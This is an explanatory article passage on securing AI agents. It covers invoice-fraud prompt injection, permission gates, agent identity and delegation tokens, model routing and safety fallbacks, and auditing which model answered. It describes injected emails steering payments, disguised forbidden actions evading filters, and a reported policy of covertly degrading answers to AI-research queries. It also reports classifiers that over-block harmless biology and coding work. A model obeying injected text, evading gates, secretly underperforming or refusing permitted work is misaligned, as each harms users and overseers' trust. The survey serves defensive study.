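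These failures depend partly on the researchers' choice to have Progent write a new policy for each request. Progent normally writes one policy per session, which a later summary can't affect. But with a fixed policy, the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions, compared with 41 of 60 with a new policy for each request.

Better summaries would help only up to a point. Leading models often mark an injected command as suspicious, but they rarely mark a false account number. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that judges by text alone,

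P(allow genuine record) − P(allow forged record) ≤ TV,

where TV is the distance between the two kinds of text, as in the theorem of Pant and colleagues. If the fraudster copies the form of a genuine notice perfectly, TV is zero, and the system must allow both equally often.

In the solution, the agent reads the summary, while Progent receives every user message word for word. The harness numbers each message on arrival and attaches a code computed with a secret key. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, Progent allows no actions. Without the numbering, an attacker could drop a later message such as "cancel that payment" and leave the earlier ones intact. In 40 attacked test runs, no attacker's action succeeded.

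This protects what the user said, so it works well for "pay €450 to the account ending in 4403". If the user says only "pay the invoice", the account details come from a document, and Fei and colleagues acknowledge that the system then has to authenticate the document's source.

### New skills under old limits

Skills carry a greater risk than facts because they tell the agent what to do. Suppose an agent processes a supplier's invoice, takes the account number from the email and saves those steps as "how to pay an invoice". The skill now applies to every supplier. Dash and colleagues warn that an agent that revises its own skills may make this worse, because it treats each run without an error as proof that the steps are right and builds later versions on the bad one.

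One response is to have a person approve every new skill, much as Zhou's certificates require for new tools. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the agent learn freely and fixes only its authority. The operator records the agent's purpose, prohibitions and maximum permissions. A hash of this record serves as the agent's identity, and anyone can recompute it when the agent starts. Memories, skills and even the model's weights can change without changing the hash. The agent may tighten its own limits, but loosening them requires the operator's signature.

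A gate outside the model checks what each action would do, so renaming "edit the test results" to "tidy up files" doesn't help. The gate also has to check combinations of actions. A skill that reads a password may be acceptable, and so may a skill that sends a message, but a skill that reads a password and sends it away is not. The gate catches this only if it treats the flow of the password into the message as a separate effect, because neither action has that effect alone.

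Qin and colleagues prove that, over a run of *n* actions,

P(the agent ever exceeds its authority) ≤ δ_gate(*n*) + δ_software + δ_hash.

The terms on the right are the chances that the gate misjudges an action, that the agent gets around the gate through a software flaw, and that someone defeats the hash. Nothing the agent learns appears in the formula, so a badly mistaken lesson can make the agent useless without giving it more power. The proof assumes that the learning parts of the system cannot write to the gate, the operator's record or the store of signatures.

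The first term is now the difficult one, because working out the effects of an arbitrary program before running it is very hard. Qin and colleagues say they have not solved this problem. They tested 32 attempts to disguise a forbidden action. A filter that checked names and stated intentions allowed 75% of them, while a monitor that tracked what the program did as it ran allowed none.

The limit, like a capability, also has to be narrow enough to prevent misuse. A limit of "may make payments" would let the invoice skill send €450 to the fraudster every month. Narrowing it to "may pay accounts on the supplier list" would prevent this, as long as the agent cannot add accounts to the list.

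## Agent identity and delegated permission, from 2024

A company can restrict its assistant to paying accounts on its supplier list, but its bank can't see that list. When the bank receives a payment order, it has to work out which assistant sent it, on whose behalf, and how much that person allowed the assistant to spend. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI systems carry identifiers for such situations, as aircraft carry tail numbers.

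The ID consists of a unique identifier and a set of attributes, such as the developer's description of the system, its certifications and its past incidents. It belongs to an instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with its history. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if only one of them has read a fraudster's email.

Other schemes attach the identifier to the model, the operator or the user, and the choice determines who has to answer for the €450 payment:

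| The ID belongs to | What it reveals | Who can act on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Which model wrote the payment order | The developer, by retraining or withdrawing the model | Which of its many copies was involved |
| The instance | Which conversation led to the payment | The company running the assistant, by stopping that session | Who the user is, unless the ID links to an account |
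| The operator | Which company ran the assistant | The bank or a court, by contacting that company | Which user and which conversation |
| The user | On whose behalf the assistant paid | The bank, by checking what the user allowed | Whether the user, the model or the email chose the account |

None of these IDs would identify the fraudster, because the assistant that pays him belongs to his victim. They help more when the wrongdoer runs the agent. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates sub-agents at several AI companies to place them. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID, which links back to the original agent, so the police can trace the calls to the user. But a careful scammer could paste the instructions into a fresh session, which would have no link to the old one, or run a model without an ID on his own computer.

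An ID also has to resist forgery. Encryption protects it in transit, and a signature stops an attacker from creating one in someone else's name. It is harder to stop an attacker from copying a genuine ID and attaching it to their own agent. To prevent that, the signature has to tie the ID to a particular request or output.

A second paper by Chan, Wei and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), treats the link to a legal person as a separate step, which it calls identity binding. It compares this to a licence plate, which lets the authorities find a car's driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

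### Three tokens for one payment

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user could prove to a third party that she had given an agent a task. The method builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". The company that runs the login, in this case Google, is called the OpenID provider.

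The scheme uses three tokens. The provider signs the first, an ordinary ID token describing the user. The second describes an agent the user has registered with the provider, and can list the agent's capabilities and limitations. The third, which is new, is a delegation token that the user signs herself. It contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, the limits of the grant, and an expiry date. If a thief presented the delegation token with a different agent's description, the hash would not match.

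The user also needs a way to state the limits. South and colleagues propose that she write them in ordinary language, that a language model translate them into formal rules, and that she approve the result. They recommend that the rules restrict resources, such as files and accounts, because software can list these exactly, whereas a task like "deal with the invoices" has no clear boundary. They acknowledge that she may overlook errors in the translation, and that an attacker might try to influence the translating model.

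Such proof matters legally because, under the doctrine of apparent authority, an agent's act may bind a principal if a reasonable outsider would have thought the agent had permission. It is uncertain how courts will apply this doctrine to AI agents, although South and colleagues cite a ruling that held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. With a signed grant, the bank would not have to rely on the agent's apparent permission.

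### Who signs what

Several other mechanisms already cover parts of this problem, and each gives the receiver a different piece of information:

| Mechanism | Who signs | What they sign | What the receiver learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator of the bot | Each web request | Which operator's key signed the request |
| Agent card in A2A | The agent's publisher | A description of the agent | That nobody has altered the description |
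| OAuth access token | The authorization server (some tokens are unsigned references) | A grant of rights | Which rights the caller holds |
| Workload certificate, as in SPIFFE | An identity service for running programs | A short-lived certificate | Which approved process is connecting |
| Payment mandate in AP2 | The user | A purchase, or conditions for one | What the user approved |

Web Bot Auth lets websites authenticate bots, many of which identify themselves only by a name in the request that anyone can copy. Under a draft from the IETF's Web Bot Auth mailing list, the bot signs its requests and adds a Signature-Agent header, which points the website to a directory, at a standard address, that holds the operator's public keys. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (2026), adds a card describing the bot, with fields borrowed from OAuth's registration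 format. The website can then tell a known company's bot from an impostor, but the protocol doesn't identify the user or show what she permitted.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol from Google that lets agents built by different companies find each other and exchange tasks. An agent's card lists its skills and address. Otsuka and colleagues note that signing a card protects only the card's integrity, and that A2A leaves decisions about identity and permission to other protocols. If the supplier had a billing agent with a signed card, the assistant could check that the card was genuine, but would still have no evidence about the account ending in 9127.

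AP2, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, comes closest to what is needed for the invoice. In the version published in September 2025, the merchant and the user both sign the final purchase if the user is present. A user who will be away signs instructions in advance, such as a price limit. AP2 calls these signed records mandates. Like a capability, a mandate stops the fraud only if it names the account ending in 4403.

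### Limits that shrink and totals that grow

Suppose a user signs a grant that allows an assistant to spend €500 until Friday. The assistant delegates the work to a finance agent, with a limit of €200 per payment. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, requires the receiving service to validate the chain of grants and confirm that no one delegated more permission than they had. This chain is valid because any single payment within the €200 limit is also within the €500 limit.

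The finance agent now sends the bank four requests:

| Request | Finance agent's limit: €200 per payment | User's limit: €500 | Bank's decision | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €450 | Exceeds it | Within it | Refuse | €0 |
| €180 | Within it | Within it | Pay | €180 |
| €180 | Within it | Within it | Pay | €360 |
| €180 | Within it | Within it | Pay | €540 |

The bank has refused the genuine invoice and let the agent overspend by €40. Every check was correct. The trouble is that attenuation compares one permission with another, while the user wanted a limit on the sum:

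payment 1 + payment 2 + … + payment *n* ≤ €500.

No single payment satisfies or breaks this condition by itself, so somebody has to remember the earlier ones.

The bank could do that by keeping a running total for the user's original grant and adding every payment in the chain to it. It would then refuse the third €180 payment. This works as long as all the money passes through one bank. If the finance agent sends two of the payments through the bank and one through a card company, the bank counts €360 and the card company counts €180, so neither refuses a payment.

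A running total can also fail when requests arrive together. Suppose the bank has recorded €360 and receives two requests for €130 at the same moment. If it checks both before recording either, each appears to bring the total to €490, but the user pays €620. Databases have long solved this by reserving the money before approving the payment, but every service involved has to reserve it from the same budget.

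The assistant could avoid a shared pot by dividing the budget in advance. If it gave three agents total limits of €200, €200 and €100, they could never spend more than €500 between them, but none of them could pay a €450 invoice.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) gives the example of a user who gives an AI travel agent called Atlas a $5,000 budget for a trip to Paris. Atlas passes $1,500 of it to a second agent that books flights, and the airline can verify that this is less than $5,000. But if Atlas also grants $2,000 for hotels, $1,000 for restaurants and $1,000 for local transport, the total is $5,500, even though each grant is within the budget. Each company sees only the grant that applies to it.

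Their procedure reduces this risk by first issuing tokens that let agents hold seats and rooms but not pay for them. Atlas then shows the user the complete plan and issues payment tokens, for more precise amounts, only after she agrees. She sees the total before any payment is made, provided that Atlas adds it up correctly. The procedure is better suited to booking a holiday than to a company paying hundreds of invoices a week.

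The user can also stop everything by revoking Atlas's token, because a service that checks the chain will then find its first link invalid. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that revocation is hard, and perhaps impossible, if services check tokens entirely offline, so they accept the delay of an online check. The online service that checks tokens could also keep the spending total, but it would then have a record of everything the user's agents buy.

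Surapani and colleagues name "aggregation bounds" and run-time enforcement as the two principal unresolved gaps in agent authorization. They discuss aggregation in terms of information flow. Spending poses the same difficulty, because several actions that a policy allows individually can add up to something it was meant to prevent.

### Checking the action instead of the agent

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes controlling AI agents in the way institutions control powerful people. Before a doctor can prescribe a controlled drug, separate authorities have to confirm the patient's record, the absence of dangerous interactions and the doctor's licence, but nobody audits the doctor's reasoning. Similarly, agents would lose the power to carry out high-risk actions and would have to collect evidence instead.

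For the invoice, the assistant would hold no bank credentials. It would send a request to pay €450 to the account ending in 4403 to a separate program, the hub. The hub would reply with a random number identifying the request and a list of the evidence it needs. The assistant would then send the number to several independent services, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls oracles. The supplier registry might confirm the account, the warehouse might confirm the delivery, and the accounting system might confirm that nobody has paid the invoice yet. Each oracle would sign its answer along with the request number and an expiry time.

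The assistant carries the answers back like a courier. It can't forge them, because it doesn't have the oracles' keys, and it can't reuse last month's, because they contain a different number. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule:

pay only if (account confirmed) and (goods delivered) and (invoice unpaid) and (spent this week + €450 ≤ €500).

The hub rejects a payment if any evidence is missing. The payment to the account ending in 9127 fails because the registry has no matching supplier, however persuasive the email was. The last condition also handles the three payments of €180, as long as every payment goes through the hub and the hub reserves the money while checking each one.

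This moves the identity problem from agents to oracles, where it is easier to solve. Agents are numerous and may exist for only a few minutes, whereas a company needs perhaps a handful of oracles and can register their keys in advance.

The request number alone may not be enough to link the evidence to the action. In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent wants to release new software, and a testing service signs a statement that the tests passed. The statement includes the request number but no hash of the tested software. If the agent chooses what to submit for testing, it could submit an older version that passes. Similarly, an assistant could ask the registry about account 4403 and then pay account 9127. The registry's statement should therefore include the account number, and the hub should compare it with the payment order.

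Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. An oracle can sign a false statement, as the registry would if the purchasing department had already added the fraudster's account to it. A fact can change between the check and the payment, so the expiry time has to be short. Someone must also decide which actions count as high-risk. An agent can divide a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, and the rule above catches one version of this, split payments, only because its author thought of it. So far the evidence for the design is a proof of concept and two worked examples. The overhead of collecting several signatures also makes the design a poor fit for routine operations.

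### Standards and adoption in late 2026

The IETF has an active working group on Web Bot Auth with an approved charter, according to the group's page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*. In December 2025 the IETF listed five related drafts, all individual proposals without formal standing. The group was still deciding its scope in April 2026, when *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) set out possible uses to inform the discussion.

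The basic question from 2024 was also still open. At the IETF's meeting in San Francisco in late 2026, as Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, recounts, the working groups for OAuth and for workload identity held a joint session on OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan, a consultant on digital identity, writes that the community has not always distinguished between a piece of software and one running instance of it. That hardly mattered for a calendar app. It matters for an agent that creates sub-agents, because a service may need to block one of them without blocking every customer of the same product. (Another session discussed how to trace agents' delegations and interactions.)

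The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity with five areas of focus, and a related initiative on agent standards began in February 2026. In April, Otsuka and colleagues found that the concept paper gave no guidance on implementation. In August, Fisher (2026) again argued for a strong identity foundation for agents in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post written with Ryan Galluzzo.

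China is taking a more centralised approach. According to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, the country's first national standard for connecting agents has seven parts and includes a unified framework for managing their identities. Estonia also plans to assign digital identities to agents. The EU's digital identity wallet is for citizens, and Otsuka and colleagues do not count it as a solution for agents.

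Blockchain developers have written their own standards that let an agent register an identity and a reputation on a public ledger. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 13 Ethereum standards specifically for AI or agents, two of them final. They caution that a draft may already be in use, so the count measures the maturity of the documents more than their adoption.

Adoption inside companies is low. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and others let agents use an employee's credentials. With a shared key, the bank's records would show that the company paid €450 to the account ending in 9127, but not which agent made the payment. More elaborate delegation tokens can't fix that until each agent has its own credentials.

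### Privacy, tracking and gatekeeping

The strongest reason to identify agents is liability. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that books a trip over budget or buys something its user had forbidden. Deciding who should pay then requires a record of who was involved and what authority they had. Identification also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. In 2025 Chan and colleagues cited the case of a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

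Flanagan's main worry is that services could combine what they learn. A person who visits several airline websites reveals little, but her agent's instructions might reveal that she needs a flight compatible with a medical condition, below a certain price, in time for a job interview that her employer doesn't know about. An identifier that stays the same everywhere would let the services piece this together, although no one in the transaction needs all of it. South and colleagues concede that their scheme has a version of this problem, because the OpenID provider can observe which services a user's agents visit.

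One technical reply is for the provider to give the agent a different pseudonym at each service, though this adds complexity. Another is for the user to prove a single fact without revealing the rest. x401, a protocol from the identity company Proof, lets a website ask an agent for particular evidence, such as its user's authority to sign for a company. Proof's digital ID can supply such evidence without exposing the user's complete identity record, according to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization*. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend a type of signature that prevents services from linking two such proofs. *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, an individual draft by Rescorla and Barnes (2026), proposes that websites sort wanted bots from unwanted ones, and limit how often bots visit, without tying a request to a specific sender.

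Unlinkable payments make the spending total harder to enforce, because services can't add up three payments of €180 if they can't tell that the same agent made them. An issuer can address this by providing the €500 budget in advance as ten anonymous single-use vouchers of €50, nine of which would cover the €450 invoice. The agent can't exceed the budget however it spreads the vouchers, and the issuer only has to check that nobody uses one twice.

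A lasting identifier can also make an agent a target. Attackers who learn which services the agent often uses could plant prompt injections there, and an invoice fraudster would benefit from knowing which assistant handles a company's payments. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that advertisers and political actors might also try to influence people through their assistants.

If websites demand IDs that only large AI companies can issue, people who run their own agents will have to go through those companies or lose access to those sites. Some websites may welcome this for commercial reasons. Flanagan observes that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens existing business models. An ID linked to a user's history could also lead services to refuse people who merely resemble past fraudsters.

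Chan and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in their 2024 proposal. They suggested a free, automatic service for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which does the same for website certificates. They recommended requiring IDs mainly for consequential actions, such as large payments, and letting agents without one continue to use services, perhaps at a slower rate. This limit seems right. A bank already knows whose money it is moving, so the user loses little extra privacy when the assistant is identified, while a website that only shows train times has no comparable need for an ID.

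Certification would be a weaker basis for letting agents in. The 2025 paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, probably because the operators of untrustworthy sites had the most reason to get one.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent to its owner after something has gone wrong, without registering every agent beforehand or constantly exposing its identity. An investigator places distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the AI company searches for it on its side. A plain string of text is enough if the owner isn't hiding. If the owner filters or rewords incoming text, the investigator puts the signal into the text's meaning, so that removing it also makes the agent worse at its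 task. In tests on real agents, plain canaries were detected almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and semantic canaries still worked under attack.

For most people this approach is less intrusive than a permanent ID, although the AI company has to be able to search its customers' traffic. It fails if the owner runs an open-weight model on his own machine, because no provider has records that could lead to him.

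## Routing requests between models and proving which model answered, from 2025

A genuine agent ID can name the wrong model, because a company may register an assistant as running on one model while the provider's router sends some of its requests to another. A router may apply a fixed rule, such as sending every request with an attachment to a large model, or use a classifier, a small model that scores each request for difficulty or risk.

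The usual reason for routing is cost. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, OpenAI charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5, and a fifth of that for GPT-5 Mini. A million requests with 1,000 input and 500 output tokens each would cost $6,250 on GPT-5. If a router sent 80% of them to GPT-5 Mini, the bill would fall to $2,250.

The saving is worthwhile only if Mini's extra mistakes are cheap. The larger model is the better choice when

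(error rate of small model − error rate of large model) × loss per error > difference in price.

The larger model costs about half a cent more for the €450 invoice, so it pays for itself if it prevents one wrong payment in 90,000. A router that scores only difficulty would probably still choose Mini, because copying an account number from an email looks easy.

Companies also use routing as a safeguard. A router designed to save money sends harder requests to a stronger model, but a safeguard may send a request that looks like preparation for a cyberattack to a weaker model, which would help an attacker less. Because people reword requests to get past safeguards, designers tend to make them catch doubtful requests, many of which are harmless.

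### The GPT-5 router

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand and which answers they preferred. Once a user reached the usage limit, smaller versions of the models handled further requests.

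OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted GPT-5's router as a replacement for a menu of models that he called a "very confusing mess", but many users disliked it. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, describes complaints about lost control, uneven quality and the disappearance of older models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who has studied routing, suspected, but couldn't confirm, that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which gave contradictory answers.

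OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing, and it brought GPT-4o back for some paying users. It also let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes. The Decoder reported that users could now see which model had written an answer by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the router chose an unsuitable model.

The router increased free users' use of more expensive models, though some users suspected that it existed to push them onto cheaper ones. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that free users' use of reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7% in four months, and that the router hurt the number of daily users, who preferred quick answers to better ones. In December 2025 OpenAI ended automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its low-priced Go plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default.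 Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a way to save money, which may also have been a reason for it.

The user's subscription now determines much of the choice of model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 introduce "GPT-6" in the chat tab. Paying users get GPT-6 Sol, Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, and the Pro reasoning option uses GPT-6 Astra. A company that records only "GPT-6" can't tell from its records which of the three models answered a request.

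### Rerouting distress and suspected cyberattacks

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. It argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

People who had chosen GPT-4o noticed the switches and objected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the switches were temporary and made message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A user who didn't think to ask could easily attribute the change in tone to GPT-4o. Neither the announcement nor Turley's reply gives a rate of false alarms. The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*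 reports that OpenAI later decided to send sensitive parts of a conversation to an updated version of the fast model instead, so that help would come sooner.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that look for suspicious cyber activity on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a weaker model. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate work, but it gave no error rate. The checks initially applied mostly to whole accounts, so a flagged developer could lose GPT-5.3-Codex even for unrelated tasks. Developers could regain access by verifying their identity under OpenAI's Trusted Access programme.

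OpenAI said that API logs would show the responding model and that its coding tools would display notices, starting with a test version of one tool. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a developer reports getting no notice. The model had become slower and felt different, so the developer turned on logging and found that "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" was answering. The developer says the identity check was already complete. One complaint doesn't establish an error rate, but a user without logs would have had only a feeling that something had changed.

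### Anthropic's fallbacks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that check every request. If one of them fires, a less capable model can answer instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* give the current arrangements:

| What the classifier flags | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
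|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Development of frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | An Opus model | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

The user sees a notice, and the answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on that model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Programmers who use the API have to set up fallbacks themselves; otherwise, they receive a refusal.

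The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services. Anthropic warns that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. In the invoice case, this would give the fraudster some influence over which model handles his email, and models differ widely in how well they resist injections. A company could avoid the problem by disabling model switching for any assistant that makes payments, but this would cause more interruptions.

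Fable 5's safeguards produced many false positives by design. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the rules from which the classifier learns, retrained it, and measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Professional work in fields such as virology and drug design still triggers fallbacks. Anthropic made the cybersecurity safeguards stricter after Amazon researchers found a way around them, training a new classifier that stops the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company acknowledges that this classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

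Neither post gives the share of fallbacks that are mistakes. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays a figure of under 5% of sessions, but that includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks. If 50 of every 1,000 sessions fell back and only one of the 1,000 was dangerous, 49 fallbacks would affect harmless users even if the classifiers caught the dangerous session.

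Users may also pay for a classifier's mistakes. In June, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that input was free if a classifier blocked the request before any output. By September, Anthropic was charging for such blocks in biology, model development and reasoning extraction, because it wanted to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards and because its false-positive rates were lowest in these areas. The fallback model's answer costs extra.

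### A safeguard without a notice

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users couldn't see. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, the model would answer but deliberately give worse help. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics said a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user it won't.

Anthropic reversed the policy within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and that it could release one sooner. It called choosing the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and replaced it with a visible fallback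 to Opus 4.8.

The point about probing is fair, but secrecy also means outsiders can't check the claim of few false positives, because people who receive a weakened answer don't know to report it. A researcher comparing models would have recorded the weakened answers as Fable 5's real ability.

### Recording the model and its version

An API response normally includes the name of the model that produced it. For Fable 5, Bricken and colleagues explain that a marker shows where a blocked request fell back to another model, but later turns can go straight to the fallback model without a marker. The usage report at the end of each response is the reliable record, because it lists every model that ran. Statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. If several agents share a task, only the agent whose request was blocked switches models, so one model might read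 a supplier's email while another writes the payment order.

The model name also has to be specific enough to identify one release. A dated snapshot name such as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" does this, whereas an alias such as "gpt-5.2" points to whichever release the provider currently assigns to it. A product can also change while keeping its name. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, and on 10 February it updated the model itself, in ChatGPT and the API, under the same name. Suppose a company's assistant, built on this model, paid the wrong account on 15 January. If the company repeated the request a month later, a correct answer would do little to explain the original error.

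To repeat the January request properly, the company would need the snapshot, its system prompt from that day, the tool definitions, the email, any notes retrieved from memory, and the settings that control randomness. A hash can show which prompt was in use, but someone also has to keep the prompt's text. Companies often edit prompts without releasing new software, so a software version number alone may not identify the prompt.

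The router also has versions. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on its own services on 6 August 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow. For a time, a biology question sent to the same named model could have been answered by Fable 5 on one service and by an Opus model on another. Even a perfect record is of limited use after the provider withdraws the model snapshot, because outsiders can no longer run it.

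### Two drafts for declaring routing rules

Two individual Internet-Drafts propose standard records for these choices. *Reilly Model Routing Protocol (RMRP)* (Reilly, 2026) would have companies write their routing rules in a signed, versioned document. For every request, the router would record the model it chose, the policy version, the reason and the cost in an append-only log. The router should choose the least capable of three model tiers that is sufficient for the task, partly using a complexity score between 0 and 1. The draft doesn't specify how to compute that score, so two companies could follow the same signed policy and still send the same invoice to different models.

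*Agent Orchestration Control Layers (AOCL) Protocol* (Cowles, 2026) covers more of the harness, in eleven steps from receiving an event to writing the audit record. In the third step, a router answers known commands and simple lookups without running the rest of the process. The policy check comes fourth, so a stored answer about a supplier's account could reach the user without that check unless the company rearranged the steps. The draft also does not define signature formats.

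Neither draft has formal standing, and nobody appears to have published a test of either. AOCL was due to expire on 1 September 2026 and RMRP on 28 October. Their logs would show which model the router reported choosing, which is useful for investigating honest mistakes but doesn't prove that model ran.

### Auditing an API from outside

A provider might save money by serving a cheaper model than the one it names, or a compressed copy with less precise weights. Auditors can look for this by comparing the API's answers with those of a trusted copy. Suppose that both models are asked to name an animal, and that the genuine one chooses "otter" 30% of the time and the substitute 20%. To detect the difference four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor needs about

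*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

answers from each side, where *p* and *q* are the two rates. This gives 290. If the provider substitutes the cheaper model for only one request in ten, *q* rises to 29% and the auditor needs about 33,000.

Real audits combine many prompts and compare whole answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%, using about ten samples per prompt. They also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. Such a difference doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have compressed the model openly or configured it badly.

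The method works best for open-weight models, because the auditor can run a trusted copy. For a closed model, the auditor can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change but can't show which version was genuine. A dishonest provider could also learn to recognise the test prompts and send only those to the model it advertises.

### Running the model again

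An auditor with access to the weights can instead rerun a recorded request, but an honest rerun may give a different answer even with all deliberate randomness turned off. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. A busy server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order. The company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in 2025 when it sent one prompt to the same model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. When it kept the order of the calculations constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in its test the processing time rose from 26 seconds to 42.

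The alternative is to accept small differences. The auditor gives the model the recorded answer and checks whether each token is at or near the top of the model's ranking. This is faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the recorded tokens at once. TOPLOC, a 2025 method from the company Prime Intellect, compares compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and in its developers' tests it made no errors in detecting changed models, prompts or numerical precision. A tolerance loose enough to allow for every hardware difference might also accept a lightly compressed model.

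The auditor can rerun a random sample of answers. Suppose a provider substitutes a cheaper model in 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and the auditor reruns each answer with a probability of 1%. If every rerun of a substituted answer exposes it, the chance of missing all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Random checks therefore strongly deter routine cheating. They help a company with one disputed payment much less, because the auditor had only a 1% chance of checking that answer.

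### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can show which model answered, even when the model is closed, without revealing its weights. A protected processor hashes the software and weights it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer compares the hash with one the provider has published, which could come from the signed manifest of the model's files. The answer must also travel over a connection that ends inside the protected processor. Otherwise, the provider could show a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another.

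In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips led by researchers at Phala Network, protection slowed most typical queries by less than 7% and large models hardly at all.

The weak point is that the provider usually has physical access to the hardware. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail used such access, and equipment that cost under $1,000, to extract attestation keys from current server processors. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about which model is running. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) considers dishonest operators of this kind in its review of 20 ways to govern AI models in use. Fifteen rest on technology already in commercial production, but that readiness assumes a cooperative operator, and none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

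### Signed reasoning

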